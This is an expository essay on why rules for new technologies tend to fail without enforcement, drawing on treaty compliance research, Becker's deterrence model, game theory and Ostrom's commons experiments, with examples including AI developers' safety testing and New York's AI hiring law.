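# Why rules for new technologies tend to fail without enforcement

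## What enforcement is, and how soft and binding rules differ

Rules for technologies range from treaties and statutes to industry codes and companies' public pledges. Lawyers and political scientists have argued for decades about what makes such rules work, especially whether a rule has much effect when no institution can detect and punish violations. The debate developed around treaties on trade, arms and pollution, but it now applies equally to data protection, exports of computer chips and artificial intelligence (AI).

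Oil tankers offer an unusually clean comparison. Until the 1950s a tanker that had delivered its cargo would rinse its tanks with sea water and pump the oily mixture overboard, losing some 400 tons of oil on an average voyage by the estimate of Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*. Governments tried two remedies. They limited how much oil a captain could discharge at sea, and later they also required owners to fit equipment, such as separate tanks for ballast water, that kept most of the oil out of the water in the first place. The discharge limits did have some policing behind them, since aircraft and naval patrols looked for oil and courts could prosecute. It was thin, however, and for some offences only the country where the ship was registered could bring a case. Discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit from 1954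 to 1978, according to Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*

Owners obeyed the equipment rule almost without exception, even though most shipping states had objected to it. Separate ballast tanks added about $5 million to the price of a ship and earned the owner nothing. But an inspector in any port could see whether a ship had the tanks, and the port could detain a ship without them, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. The equipment rule and the discharge limit gave the same industry strong reasons to cheat over the same years, so Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* attributes the difference in compliance to the design of the rules. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the equipment rule was also far easier to check and prevented many violations that could only be punished afterwards under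 a discharge limit.

### The steps of enforcement

Enforcing a rule means detecting possible violations, attributing them to whoever is responsible, having someone with authority decide whether the conduct broke the rule, and imposing a sanction if it did. A sanction is any penalty for breaking a rule, such as a fine, a trade restriction, the loss of a licence or a prison term.

Enforcement can break down at any of these points. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s capped the size of warships, but the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. Attribution can fail because a patrol may find an oil spill long after the ship responsible has gone. Inspectors at loading ports could get around this problem, since a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its residue on the way. Decisions failed under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the predecessor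 of the World Trade Organization, because a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it. When American officials did know or suspect that Japan was building oversized ships, domestic politics kept them from responding effectively, as Downs and colleagues recount.

One weak step in enforcement can greatly reduce a fine's power to deter. Suppose a regulator detects half of all violations, traces half of those to a culprit and wins half of the resulting cases. A violator then has a one in eight chance of paying, so an $800,000 fine has an expected cost of only $100,000. If any of the three rates falls to zero, the size of the fine doesn't matter. Downs and colleagues argue that a punishment deters only if it hurts the violator at least as much as the violator gains from the violation. When many violations go undetected, the punishment has to hurt much more than that.

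A legislature can raise a maximum fine with a single amendment. The earlier steps are harder to put in place because they depend on enforcement capacity, meaning the staff, money, expertise, access and independence an institution needs to use its legal powers.

### Binding and enforced are different things

A binding rule creates a legal duty, whether or not anyone can enforce it. Soft law consists of written commitments, codes and guidelines that are not legally binding but can still have an effect.

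Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, pulled the ideas apart by placing international agreements on three scales. Obligation concerns whether the parties are legally bound, precision how clearly the text defines the required conduct, and delegation how much authority a third party has to interpret and apply it. An agreement can stand high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to any outside body. The three scales deliberately leave out whether anybody complies, and whether the court or agency in charge does its job. An agency may hold ample powers on paper and use them badly. (The same scholars apply the word "soft" more widely, to binding treaties that are vague or have no tribunal. The narrower sense is more useful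 for separating legal status from enforcement.)

A rule can be binding or not, and enforced or not, and all four combinations exist. The tanker equipment rule was both binding and enforced. The Forest Principles, a statement on managing forests that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio conference, were neither. They created no legal duty and set up no body to act against a government that ignored them. The two mixed cases, binding rules that are not enforced and non-binding rules that are, are more instructive.

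New York City's Local Law 144 is binding but has been weakly enforced. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers who use automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool. Violations carry civil penalties. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency in charge. The auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The audit called enforcement "ineffective", and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists mishandled complaints and inaccurate reviews among the reasons. The agency also struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose that they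 used AI, according to a notice from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Because the law requires disclosure, employers who broke that requirement also became harder to catch.

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, shows the reverse. Oxford Public International Law's *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012–2020* (2015) notes that the body's own mandate describes it as non-binding. But it reviews individual countries and publishes a "grey list" of those with serious shortcomings. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) explains that a listed country can lose foreign investment and correspondent banking, the arrangements through which banks make payments across borders. The list restricts no transactions, yet *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Verastegui Lira, 2026) estimates that listing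 cuts inflows of bank money and capital by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. Coming off the list restores only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss. Detection, attribution, decision and sanction all operate without any legal duty on the country concerned. Binding law elsewhere does give the sanction some of its force, because the banks that pull back are partly worried about their own regulators.

### Compliance and effectiveness

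Compliance is conduct that matches what a rule requires. Effectiveness is how much the rule changes conduct or outcomes from what they would have been without it. A rule can have very high compliance without having any effect.

For most of their history, international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at about the level the whaling industry wanted to catch anyway. Raustiala (2000) writes in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* that compliance was close to perfect but the quotas barely changed behaviour. Even the compliance record was partly false, since evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had doctored its catch figures. Russia's target under the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases was similar. Meyer (2014) notes in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* that the protocol measured cuts against 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed, and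 that Russian emissions had already fallen steeply by the time Russia ratified.

A rule can also change behaviour when most people break it. Most drivers exceed the speed limit on freeways, but the limit still seems to slow them down. Montana provided a rough test when it replaced its numerical daytime limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. Raustiala reports that in the opening months the share of motorists travelling above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent, and that most of these fast drivers came from other states. The old limit therefore probably had little influence on the typical Montanan but considerable influence on a small minority. Counting how many drivers obeyed the limit would not have shown this.

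High compliance with an unenforced rule may mean that enforcement is unnecessary, or only that the rule required very little. To tell which, one has to estimate what people would have done without the rule, and such estimates are often unreliable. The rule must also be definite enough for compliance to be checked. Meyer gives the example of a state's duty to accord foreign investors "fair and equitable treatment". Until somebody specifies which actions that duty forbids, nobody can say whether the state has complied.

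### Why technologies are hard to govern

New technologies make several of these problems worse. Many are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and harmful uses, so they cannot simply be banned. A fermenter that grows vaccine strains can also grow a pathogen. The rule therefore has to forbid a purpose or a way of operating, which is much harder to observe than equipment, and finding the equipment does not by itself prove a violation.

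Secrecy makes this worse. A company developing a new product has commercial reasons to hide how it works, and a military programme has stronger ones. The people best able to recognise a violation are often those who would be punished for it, or their colleagues. Verification (checking by inspection, measurement or records whether a party is doing what it declares) therefore requires access that the party would rather not give.

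Technical change can make a rule's wording outdated. A regulation that names particular machines, materials or performance thresholds is easy to apply at first, but engineers may design around it within a few years. Broader wording lasts longer but leaves more room for dispute over whether someone has broken the rule. Lawmakers can update the rule, but usually more slowly than firms update their products.

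Competition makes violations harder to deter and to punish. When firms or states believe that the first to succeed will take most of the reward, they have more to lose by delaying for safety, so deterring a violation takes a larger penalty. A government in such a race may also hesitate to punish its own leading company for fear of helping a rival country, which means a violation can go unpunished even when the evidence is complete.

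Enforcement also faces a problem of timing, known as the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life it is easy to change course, but nobody understands the eventual harms well enough to know what to change. Collingridge gives the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which considered the most serious problem to be the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. By the time the harms are plain, industries, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive. An enforcement agency set up early may therefore police the wrong thing, while one set up late faces an industry with the money and political allies to resist it. Collingridge still thought control was possible, and advised favouring technologies and decisions that remain easy to correct, and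 continuing to look for errors after a decision is made.

Some features of a technology make enforcement easier, such as a small number of actors. Citing earlier research, Mitchell (2006) notes in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* that a limited number of facilities made the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, whereas millions of people could trade in endangered species, which helps explain why the ozone treaty was much easier to enforce. A technology that only a few firms can build, or that depends on a component only a few factories can make, is easier to police than one that anybody can copy, though this advantage can disappear as costs fall.

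### A strong and a weak form of the thesis

The claim that rules fail without enforcement has a strong form and a weak form, and much confusion comes from attacking one and defending the other. The strong form is that a rule nobody enforces has no effect, which a single good counterexample would refute. One candidate is the set of non-binding commitments to cut pollution of the North Sea, which Raustiala judges to have been fairly effective, with regular reviews of progress and no evident penalties.

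The weak form holds that the more a rule demands, the more enforcement it needs. A rule's demands are measured by how far the required conduct is from what people would have done anyway, which the literature on treaties calls depth of cooperation. Downs and colleagues write that "the deeper the agreement is, the greater the punishments required to support it". A few successful voluntary codes do not refute this version, because they may have required little or suited the interests of those who signed. Evidence against it would be a series of rules that were burdensome to obey and tempting to break, yet widely effective without any institution able to punish violations.

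Scholars take three broad positions on enforcement. The enforcement school, which includes Downs and colleagues, holds that ambitious rules will fail unless violators can expect to lose more than they gain. The managerial school, whose best-known members are the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, replies that most violations come from unclear rules, lack of means or changed circumstances, so consultation, openness and practical help achieve more than punishment. Others would combine the two, starting with persuasion and soft rules and using sanctions only against those who do not respond.

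## The case that rules need enforcement

Thomas Hobbes made the best-known statement of the case for enforcement in *Leviathan* (1651): "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He argued that people's natural passions pull them towards partiality, pride and revenge, and that only fear of punishment holds them to their promises. He also thought that people willingly keep rules when they can do so safely, but that nobody is safe keeping them alone when others may not. A power able to punish therefore restrains people who would cheat and protects those who would rather keep the rules.

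### The price of a violation

In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1968) expressed the point about temptation mathematically. He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in some other way. Let G be the gain from breaking a rule, f the penalty, and p the probability that the violator ends up paying it. The violator keeps G whether or not they pay f, so the violation is worth G − pf on average. To deter someone who cares only about the average result, the penalty must therefore be larger than G divided by p.

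Suppose an AI developer can save $200 million by skipping a safety test, and has a 10 per cent chance of being caught and fined. The fine would have to exceed $2 billion to deter it. California's law on frontier AI allows a fine of at most $1 million for one violation, which would have an expected cost of $100,000, or one two-thousandth of the saving. Even if the regulator caught every violation, the developer would still come out $199 million ahead.

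A regulator can raise the expected penalty by catching more violators or by punishing them harder. In the example, doubling the chance of detection to 20 per cent halves the necessary fine to $1 billion. The violator loses the same amount on average either way, but someone who dislikes risk will fear a small chance of a ruinous fine more than a large chance of a modest one, and someone who likes risk will fear it less. Experienced judges commonly held that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and Becker showed that this would be true only of offenders who like risk. He cites two early studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. These were crimes such as robbery and burglary, so the result may not apply to companies.

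Detection and punishment also differ in what they cost the public. Police, investigators and courts are expensive, but a fine costs society little beyond collection because it moves money from one party to another. A prison term uses up money and also hurts the prisoner. If offenders cared only about the average penalty they faced, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few and fine them enormous sums. Becker notes that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries similarly combined severe punishments with little chance of capture. The same reasoning implies that a government should tolerate some violations, since at some point catching one more offender costs more than the harm it prevents. Becker's condition gives the cost of deterrence, but whether deterrence is worth that cost depends on how much damage the violations do.

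### A race between two developers

The developer in that example decides alone, but companies in a race also have to consider what their rivals will do, which can lead them all to a choice none of them wants. For example, suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to test a new system before release. The numbers below are invented and represent how well each developer does, with A's result first.

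| | B tests | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A skips the test | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. Skipping is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both skip and each gets 2. Each would have received 3 if both had tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma. According to *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, it is the only two-player game in which each side has one choice that is always best for it, yet those choices leave both worse off than another possible outcome would.

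A regulator can change these payoffs by imposing an expected fine of F on any developer that skips the test. If its rival tests, a developer then gets 4 − F by skipping and 3 by testing. If its rival skips, it gets 2 − F by skipping and 1 by testing. When F is greater than 1, testing is better in both cases, so both developers test, each gets 3, and neither pays the fine. If each unit in the table is worth $200 million and the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the actual fine again has to exceed $2 billion.

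Each developer gains from a fine that applies to both, so each has a reason to support one. But if the fine applies only to A, perhaps because B is in another country, A will test and B will skip. A then gets 1 and B gets 4, which leaves A worse off than with no rule at all, when it got 2. A company may therefore sincerely favour strict enforcement for the whole industry but oppose enforcement that stops at the border. The necessary fine also grows with the prize for winning. If skipping alone brought 40 instead of 4, the expected fine would have to exceed 37.

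Many rules do not involve a race of this kind. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the examples of international rules for bank transfers and for handling emergencies at sea. Countries may prefer different rules, but once they have settled on one, none gains by departing from it, so such agreements need no punishment. Much of the disagreement over enforcement is about how many real agreements resemble the race and how many resemble the rules for bank transfers, a factual question that game theory cannot settle.

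### How much cooperation a threat can support

Countries usually have no regulator above them to fine them, but they can still punish one another by withdrawing cooperation, as long as they expect to keep dealing with each other. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom modeled two trading countries to work out how ambitious an agreement such threats can support.

Without a treaty, each country in the model charges a tariff of 100 per cent on the other's goods. Both would benefit if both cut their tariffs, but each would benefit even more if only the other did. This resembles the race between the developers, except that a tariff can take any value, so treaties can be shallow or deep. If one country cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a set number of periods, and both go back to high tariffs. The treaty holds if a country would lose at least as much during this punishment as it would gain by cheating.

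As tariff cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Each country had already chosen the tariff that suited it best, so it has almost nothing to gain by reversing a slight cut. It has more to gain by reversing a large cut, which takes it much further from its preferred tariff. In the formula that Downs and colleagues use, the gain from one period of cheating rises with the square of the cut, so doubling the cut quadruples the gain.

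A punishment also deters less because much of it lies in the future. The model uses a discount factor of 0.95, so a loss one period from now counts for 95 per cent of the same loss today, and a loss two periods away for about 90 per cent. If the treaty is worth B to a country in each period, the discounted loss is 0.95B when the country loses it for one period and about 1.85B when it loses it for two. If the country loses the treaty forever, the total is 19B, because the later losses shrink towards zero and their sum levels off at that figure.

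To sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, countries must threaten to punish cheating for two periods. The deepest cut that any threat can sustain, even one of endless punishment, is 37.19 per cent. Beyond that, a country gains more than nineteen times the treaty's benefit per period by cheating for a single period, so it comes out ahead however long the other refuses to cooperate. Two countries therefore cannot trust each other to make deeper cuts, even when both could gain from them.

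The limit of 37.19 depends on the payoffs that Downs and colleagues chose. It may be lower in practice, because governments often fail to notice violations, and a government that abandons a treaty to punish its partner also loses the benefits. It may also be higher, because governments have other ways to punish. Downs mentions stopping a promised loan, shutting a violator out of other agreements and charging a fine. The link between depth and punishment is more general and holds whenever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty.

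Cooperation is also harder to sustain in larger groups. A country that keeps to a pollution agreement also cleans the air of countries that do not, so each has a reason to leave the effort to others. As membership grows, each also has less reason to take the trouble to punish a violator. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proves for one version of the many-player dilemma that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation without outside enforcement. Depending on the problem, that limit can be below three countries or can be 200 or more.

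### What a good compliance record can hide

States keep most of their treaties and seldom punish anyone for breaking one, which seems to contradict the case for enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept that description but dispute the conclusion that enforcement is unimportant. They compare it to the reasoning of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three quarters of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. Because both sets of orchestras make few mistakes, she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money.

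She overlooks that an orchestra with little time to rehearse will choose easier music to avoid embarrassment, perhaps Haydn instead of Mahler. Governments choose treaties similarly. They rarely spend years negotiating a promise they expect to break, so when they cannot enforce a demanding treaty, they tend to sign an easy one and keep it.

Some well-known agreements fit this account. SALT II, an arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, required both to reduce their missile launchers and bombers but left room for their stocks of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Mediterranean governments agreed on a plan against pollution by dropping any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution increased. By contrast, when governments made much deeper cuts to trade barriers in the talks that created the World Trade Organization, they also took away the losing side's power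 to veto a ruling. The organization adopts rulings automatically unless every member objects.

Other agreements fit the theory less well. START, a later nuclear treaty, cut missiles and bombers by about 30 per cent and warheads by 40 per cent, but provided for no sanctions. Downs and colleagues concede that some deep agreements need little enforcement, but they doubt that START was as deep as it looks, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have disarmed anyway. They may well be right, but their reply exposes a weakness in the theory. A defender can explain away almost any successful unenforced treaty by arguing afterwards that it required little.

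The number of punishments, like the number of violations, is a poor guide to whether enforcement matters. If a threat of punishment works, nobody breaks the rule and nobody has to be punished. Punishment can therefore be rare because enforcement is irrelevant or because it is highly effective. Downs points out that private settlements are just as ambiguous, since the parties may have settled only to avoid a formal case.

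Downs and two colleagues looked for a better test in the texts of fifty environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify with confidence, and ten named a specific sanction, sanctioning procedure or form of domestic enforcement. The researchers scored each agreement for the strength of its enforcement provisions and for its depth, which they measured by how much the members' behaviour had changed between the signing and the most recent published accounts. The deeper agreements tended to have stronger enforcement provisions. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

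This is good evidence that governments think ambitious agreements need enforcement, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Governments choose a treaty's goals and its sanctions together, and they might attach sanctions to demanding treaties out of habit or mistaken belief. The cleanest test would compare deep agreements that differ only in enforcement, but Downs notes that governments sign too few deep agreements without enforcement for a large-scale comparison. The enforcement score also measures what a treaty provides for, which may differ from how it is enforced in practice.

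The depth score is also flawed because it uses behaviour at the time of signing to estimate what would have happened without the treaty. A fall in pollution caused by a cheaper, cleaner technology is therefore credited to the treaty. This is a serious problem because Downs and colleagues judge that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more international cooperation than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined. Downs calls the depth measure crude and the study a small first step.

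The same fifty agreements offer some evidence on whether strict rules scare countries away. Fourteen began with wide membership, soft commitments and no coercion, in the hope that members would come to want more. Seven began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, and admitted others later. The typical strict agreement was 53 per cent deeper on the researchers' scale, and the difference remained after they allowed for the number of members. Membership of the strict agreements also grew, by 308 per cent on average. Nearly a third of the soft agreements seemed to have achieved nothing. The comparison covers only twenty-one agreements, and founders chose which kind to create, so it isn't conclusive, but it counts against the claim that strong enforcement generally stops an agreement from growing.

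### When the violator cannot pay

Becker's cheapest policy, a tiny chance of an enormous fine, works only if the violator can pay. If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, a developer that saves $200 million by skipping a test will be deterred only by a fine of more than $2 billion. But if everything it owns is worth $500 million, it can lose no more than that, so the expected cost of even a $2 billion fine is only $50 million. The regulator would have to raise the chance of detection above 40 per cent to deter it. No fine would deter a developer worth less than $200 million, even if detection were certain.

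Lawsuits after an accident are a weaker deterrent when the party at fault cannot pay what a court orders. Lawyers call such a party "judgment proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed how this affects behaviour. Somebody with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as a liability of $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it can never lose more than the $100 million.

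Once the plant is running, the company also has too little reason to make it safe. Suppose a company has assets of $200 million and an accident would do $1 billion of damage. For $5 million, the company can reduce the chance of an accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. This precaution is worth taking because it prevents $10 million of expected harm. But it saves the company only $2 million in expected payments, so a company that considers only its own money will not take it. Shavell finds that the problem is smaller where courts hold companies liable only for carelessness, because a careful company is then not liable. But a company with few enough assets will still find carelessness cheaper.

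Requiring companies to insure against the full damage can help, because the premium makes them pay for the risk in advance. This works well when the insurer can check precautions and charge careful companies less. When it cannot, compulsory insurance may make matters worse, because a fully insured company no longer risks even its own assets. A government could instead allow only companies with large assets to operate, but this would shut out smaller firms that could easily cover the expected harm. In Shavell's example, an accident at a chemical plant could cost millions but is so unlikely that the expected loss is about $100,000. The threat of prison can influence people who have no money left to lose, though prison is expensive.

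These difficulties strengthen the case for acting before any harm occurs. A licensing authority can refuse permission until a company has taken the required precautions, and an inspector can halt an unsafe operation. In either case the company loses the income from operating, and the authority does not have to recover billions of dollars from a bankrupt firm. Licensing also makes violations easier to detect, because a company that wants a licence has to show what it has done. Someone must still find and stop those who operate without one.

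A serious weakness of regulating in advance is that the regulator has to know what to require. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four considerations for choosing between rules in advance and liability afterwards: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. With a new technology, the company often knows far more than the regulator, which favours liability. If the possible harm also exceeds the company's assets, neither approach is adequate alone. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using both is generally better than using either alone. Liability gives companies some reason to deal with dangers the regulator has missed, and regulation sets a minimum for companies that liability would not deter.

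### Governments and companies that do not calculate

Becker's theory predicts that people commit fewer offences when punishment becomes more likely or more severe and other things stay the same. Becker observes that almost every theory of crime makes this central prediction, though the theories differ on the size of the effect. His theory does not assume perfect knowledge or rapid calculation. This answers much of the objection that governments and companies do not really multiply probabilities by penalties, because officials misjudge the odds, managers follow habit, and many people obey a rule because they think it right.

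Becker's idea of gain includes psychological rewards as well as money, so guilt can reduce the value of a violation just as a fine can. In the race between developers, a company that felt enough shame about skipping the test to lower its result by 1.5 would test even without a fine. But stretching the theory this way can make it empty, since one can always explain a surprising choice afterwards by supposing some hidden guilt or benefit. The theory is most useful where outsiders can measure what a violator gains and loses, as they could with ballast tanks and days of detention in port.

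Conscience may also depend on what others do, which makes Hobbes's point about safety important. Suppose that developer A feels this shame only if its rival, B, has tested, and feels free to skip if B has skipped. If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 2.5 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. A will therefore test only if it believes the chance that B will test is more than two in three. A credible fine on B for skipping can give A that confidence. Enforcement may therefore affect a company that would never need to be punished itself, and a minority of ruthless competitors may be enough to make enforcement necessary.

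Chayes and Chayes raise a different objection. If most violations are not deliberate, punishing violators will often achieve little, since a government cannot comply with a rule it does not understand or cannot afford to carry out. Downs answers that governments partly choose to be in this position. Negotiators often leave a clause vague because they could not agree on a clear one, and a government that wants to evade the clause can later use the vagueness as an excuse. If the vagueness were accidental, governments should be eager to clear it up once it caused trouble, and should usually be able to do so easily.

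A government's lack of means can also be a choice. Politicians decide how much money and attention to spend on carrying out a treaty, and they often find more of both after a scandal. Downs also warns that if governments respond to every violation with extra resources, other countries may conclude that they need not hurry to comply. This does not show that incapacity is usually an excuse. A poor country may have no laboratory to test its water, and threatening it with sanctions will not provide one.

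The weakest part of the model is perhaps that it treats a country as a single actor with a single interest. Downs uses the divided interests of politicians to explain why governments kept the penalties for breaking world trade rules low for decades. Leaders wanted other countries to keep their markets open, but they also knew that in a bad recession they might need to protect a domestic industry to win an election, and they could not predict when. So they agreed to penalties that were high enough to discourage constant cheating but low enough to accept when the political reward was large. Weak enforcement of this kind is deliberate, and leaders who benefit from it have little reason to correct it even when their countries would gain.

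## The case that norms, persuasion and help can work without punishment

Chayes and Chayes (1993), who belong to the managerial school, assume in *On Compliance* that states generally tend to keep their treaties, in line with the lawyer Louis Henkin's remark that nations observe "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". They concede that nobody has measured this and doubt that anybody could. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey and Jordan, and there is no obvious way to weigh the two borders respected against the two violated. The opposite claim, that states break their promises whenever it suits them, is just as hard to test, because one can always find some interest that a state served by keeping its word. They therefore choose their assumption for its usefulness. A theory in which states only weigh gains and losses leads to sanctions,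 yet the people who work to improve compliance mostly rely on other methods.

People who expect governments to comply without the threat of punishment give fairly mundane reasons. Officials are short of time, so a ministry that has accepted a rule will usually follow it instead of working out each month whether doing so still serves its interests. An official who wants to break the rule also has to win over colleagues. Negotiation also brings a treaty closer to what its members want. The American position for the first ozone treaty needed clearance from the departments of Commerce and Energy, the space agency, the environmental regulator and several White House offices, so many of those who might have obstructed the treaty had already had their say.

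Governments also feel bound by law. Chayes and Chayes illustrate this with the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defences against ballistic missiles. A Soviet missile defence would have drawn a limited military response if there had been no treaty, but building one in breach of the treaty would have caused outrage and put every kind of cooperation at risk. The example partly supports the enforcement school, though, because losing the other side's cooperation is a heavy penalty even when outrage is the motive.

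### Violations that nobody planned

If governments usually mean to comply with treaties, one reason they often fall short may be that treaties are ambiguous. World trade rules prohibited import quotas, so when American steelmakers demanded protection, the Nixon administration's lawyers arranged for Japanese producers to limit their own sales "voluntarily". It is still debatable whether this broke the rules. The 1963 test ban treaty ran to two or three pages and START was the size of a telephone book, but longer texts do not remove the problem, because detailed rules create loopholes and only a few experts can follow them.

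Lack of capacity is a second cause. Any government can refrain from exploding a bomb in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent it has to change what power stations and drivers do, which takes legislation, technical staff, inspectors and money. Some governments cannot measure what they emit. Chayes and Chayes note that after four years, half the members of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had not fully reported their use of the relevant chemicals. Rich countries fall short too. Inspectors in Iraq found that its nuclear weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, although both countries controlled such exports.

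The third cause is time. A treaty may require changes that take a decade, and circumstances shift while governments are making them, so a count of violations in any one year can be misleading.

The school's remedies follow from this diagnosis. They are better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial assistance, and transparency about what each party is doing. Transparency can also deter deliberate cheats without a fine. Downs and colleagues quote the managerial school arguing that likely discovery reduces the benefit of a violation. Suppose a country's secret missiles are worth 100 to it while they stay secret, but only 10 once its rival finds out and adjusts. With a 90 per cent chance of discovery, the expected gain is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10, or 19, which may not cover the expense of building them. This deterrent works only where the benefit depends on secrecy. A factory that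 tips its waste into a river saves the cost of disposal whether or not anyone finds out.

Chayes and Chayes think sanctions between states are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. Sanctions also tend to work best against poor and politically weak countries, and only major powers can impose them alone, which makes them look more like an exercise of power than of law. Retaliation can also hit the wrong target, since a country that resumes polluting to punish a polluter harms every neighbour that kept the rules. These objections are strong for sanctions between governments but weaker inside a country, where a regulator can fine one company through the ordinary courts. The port inspectors who detained tankers could likewise easily single out the ships that broke the rules.

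The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk shows what persuasion can achieve and some of its limits. The 1972 treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. The Krasnoyarsk radar was 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States argued the point for years without leaving the treaty, and eventually the Soviet Union admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. But the United States had not relied on argument alone, since it had also linked progress on future arms agreements to a solution. Some observers thought that American silence about earlier radars, up to 400 kilometres inside the border, had encouraged the Soviet Union to go further.

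Unclear rules, limited capacity and too little time do not explain every failure to comply. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, a European agreement on air pollution, had a clear, undisputed text and gave its members enough time, and governments with more political capacity did not comply better than the rest. When a rule is clear and within governments' means but some still miss it, the managerial account is incomplete without something like priorities or temptation.

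### Promises without an outside enforcer

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992), which takes its title from a line in Hobbes, examined whether people sharing a resource could keep an agreement with no outside authority to enforce it. The experiment compared groups that could talk, groups that could fine one another, and groups that talked once and could then impose fines.

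*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) describes the version with the greater temptation to cheat. Eight people each received 25 tokens a round and divided them between two markets. One paid a fixed 5 cents a token. The other represented a shared resource such as a fishery or a forest. The first tokens put into it earned far more than 5 cents, but each extra token lowered the return on all the others, and players shared the proceeds in proportion to what they had put in. The group earned the most with 36 tokens in the shared market. Players who cared only about their own earnings would put in 8 each, for a total of 64, because most of the damage from an extra token fell on the other seven. In cash, each player would earn 83 cents a round if the group put in 36 tokens, 70 cents if it put in 64, and 62.5 cents if it put in none.

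Standard game theory predicted that neither talk nor fines would make a difference, because nobody could enforce a promise, and a player who paid to fine someone else would bear the cost while the whole group benefited. In the results below, 0 per cent means that a group earned no more than the safe market would have paid, and 100 per cent means that it gained as much as possible from the shared market.

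| What players could do | Gain achieved | Gain after the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | −3% |
| Talk before each round | 62% | 62% |
| Fine one another, without talking | 39% | No improvement |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 85% | 69% |

Talk worked even though players learned only the group's total, not who had cheated. They broke their agreements 13 per cent of the time, and an angry remark about an unknown "scumbucket" was often enough to make the culprit comply again. When players had only 10 tokens, which left less room for cheating, they broke agreements 5 per cent of the time and made nearly the whole possible gain. Players therefore broke their promises more often when the temptation was greater, as the weak form of the enforcement thesis predicts.

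Fines were a poor substitute for discussion. Players paid 5 to 20 cents to take 10 to 80 cents from another player, far more often than the theory predicted. They mostly fined people who had overused the shared market, but some seem to have taken revenge on moderate users whom they suspected of fining them earlier. The cost of the fines used up the gains. Fining became useful when players had talked once beforehand, but after subtracting the cost of the fines, the combination beat repeated discussion by only seven percentage points.

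Ostrom and the other researchers then let six experienced groups decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. The four groups that adopted a plan with fines achieved 93 per cent of the possible gain and broke their agreements only 4 per cent of the time. The two groups that failed to agree on a plan achieved 56 per cent and had a defection rate of 42 per cent. Because the groups chose for themselves, the successful ones may simply have been more cooperative already. Later experiments have not settled how much fines add. In some, people who could talk did just as well without fines, and in others talking and fines together worked better than either alone.

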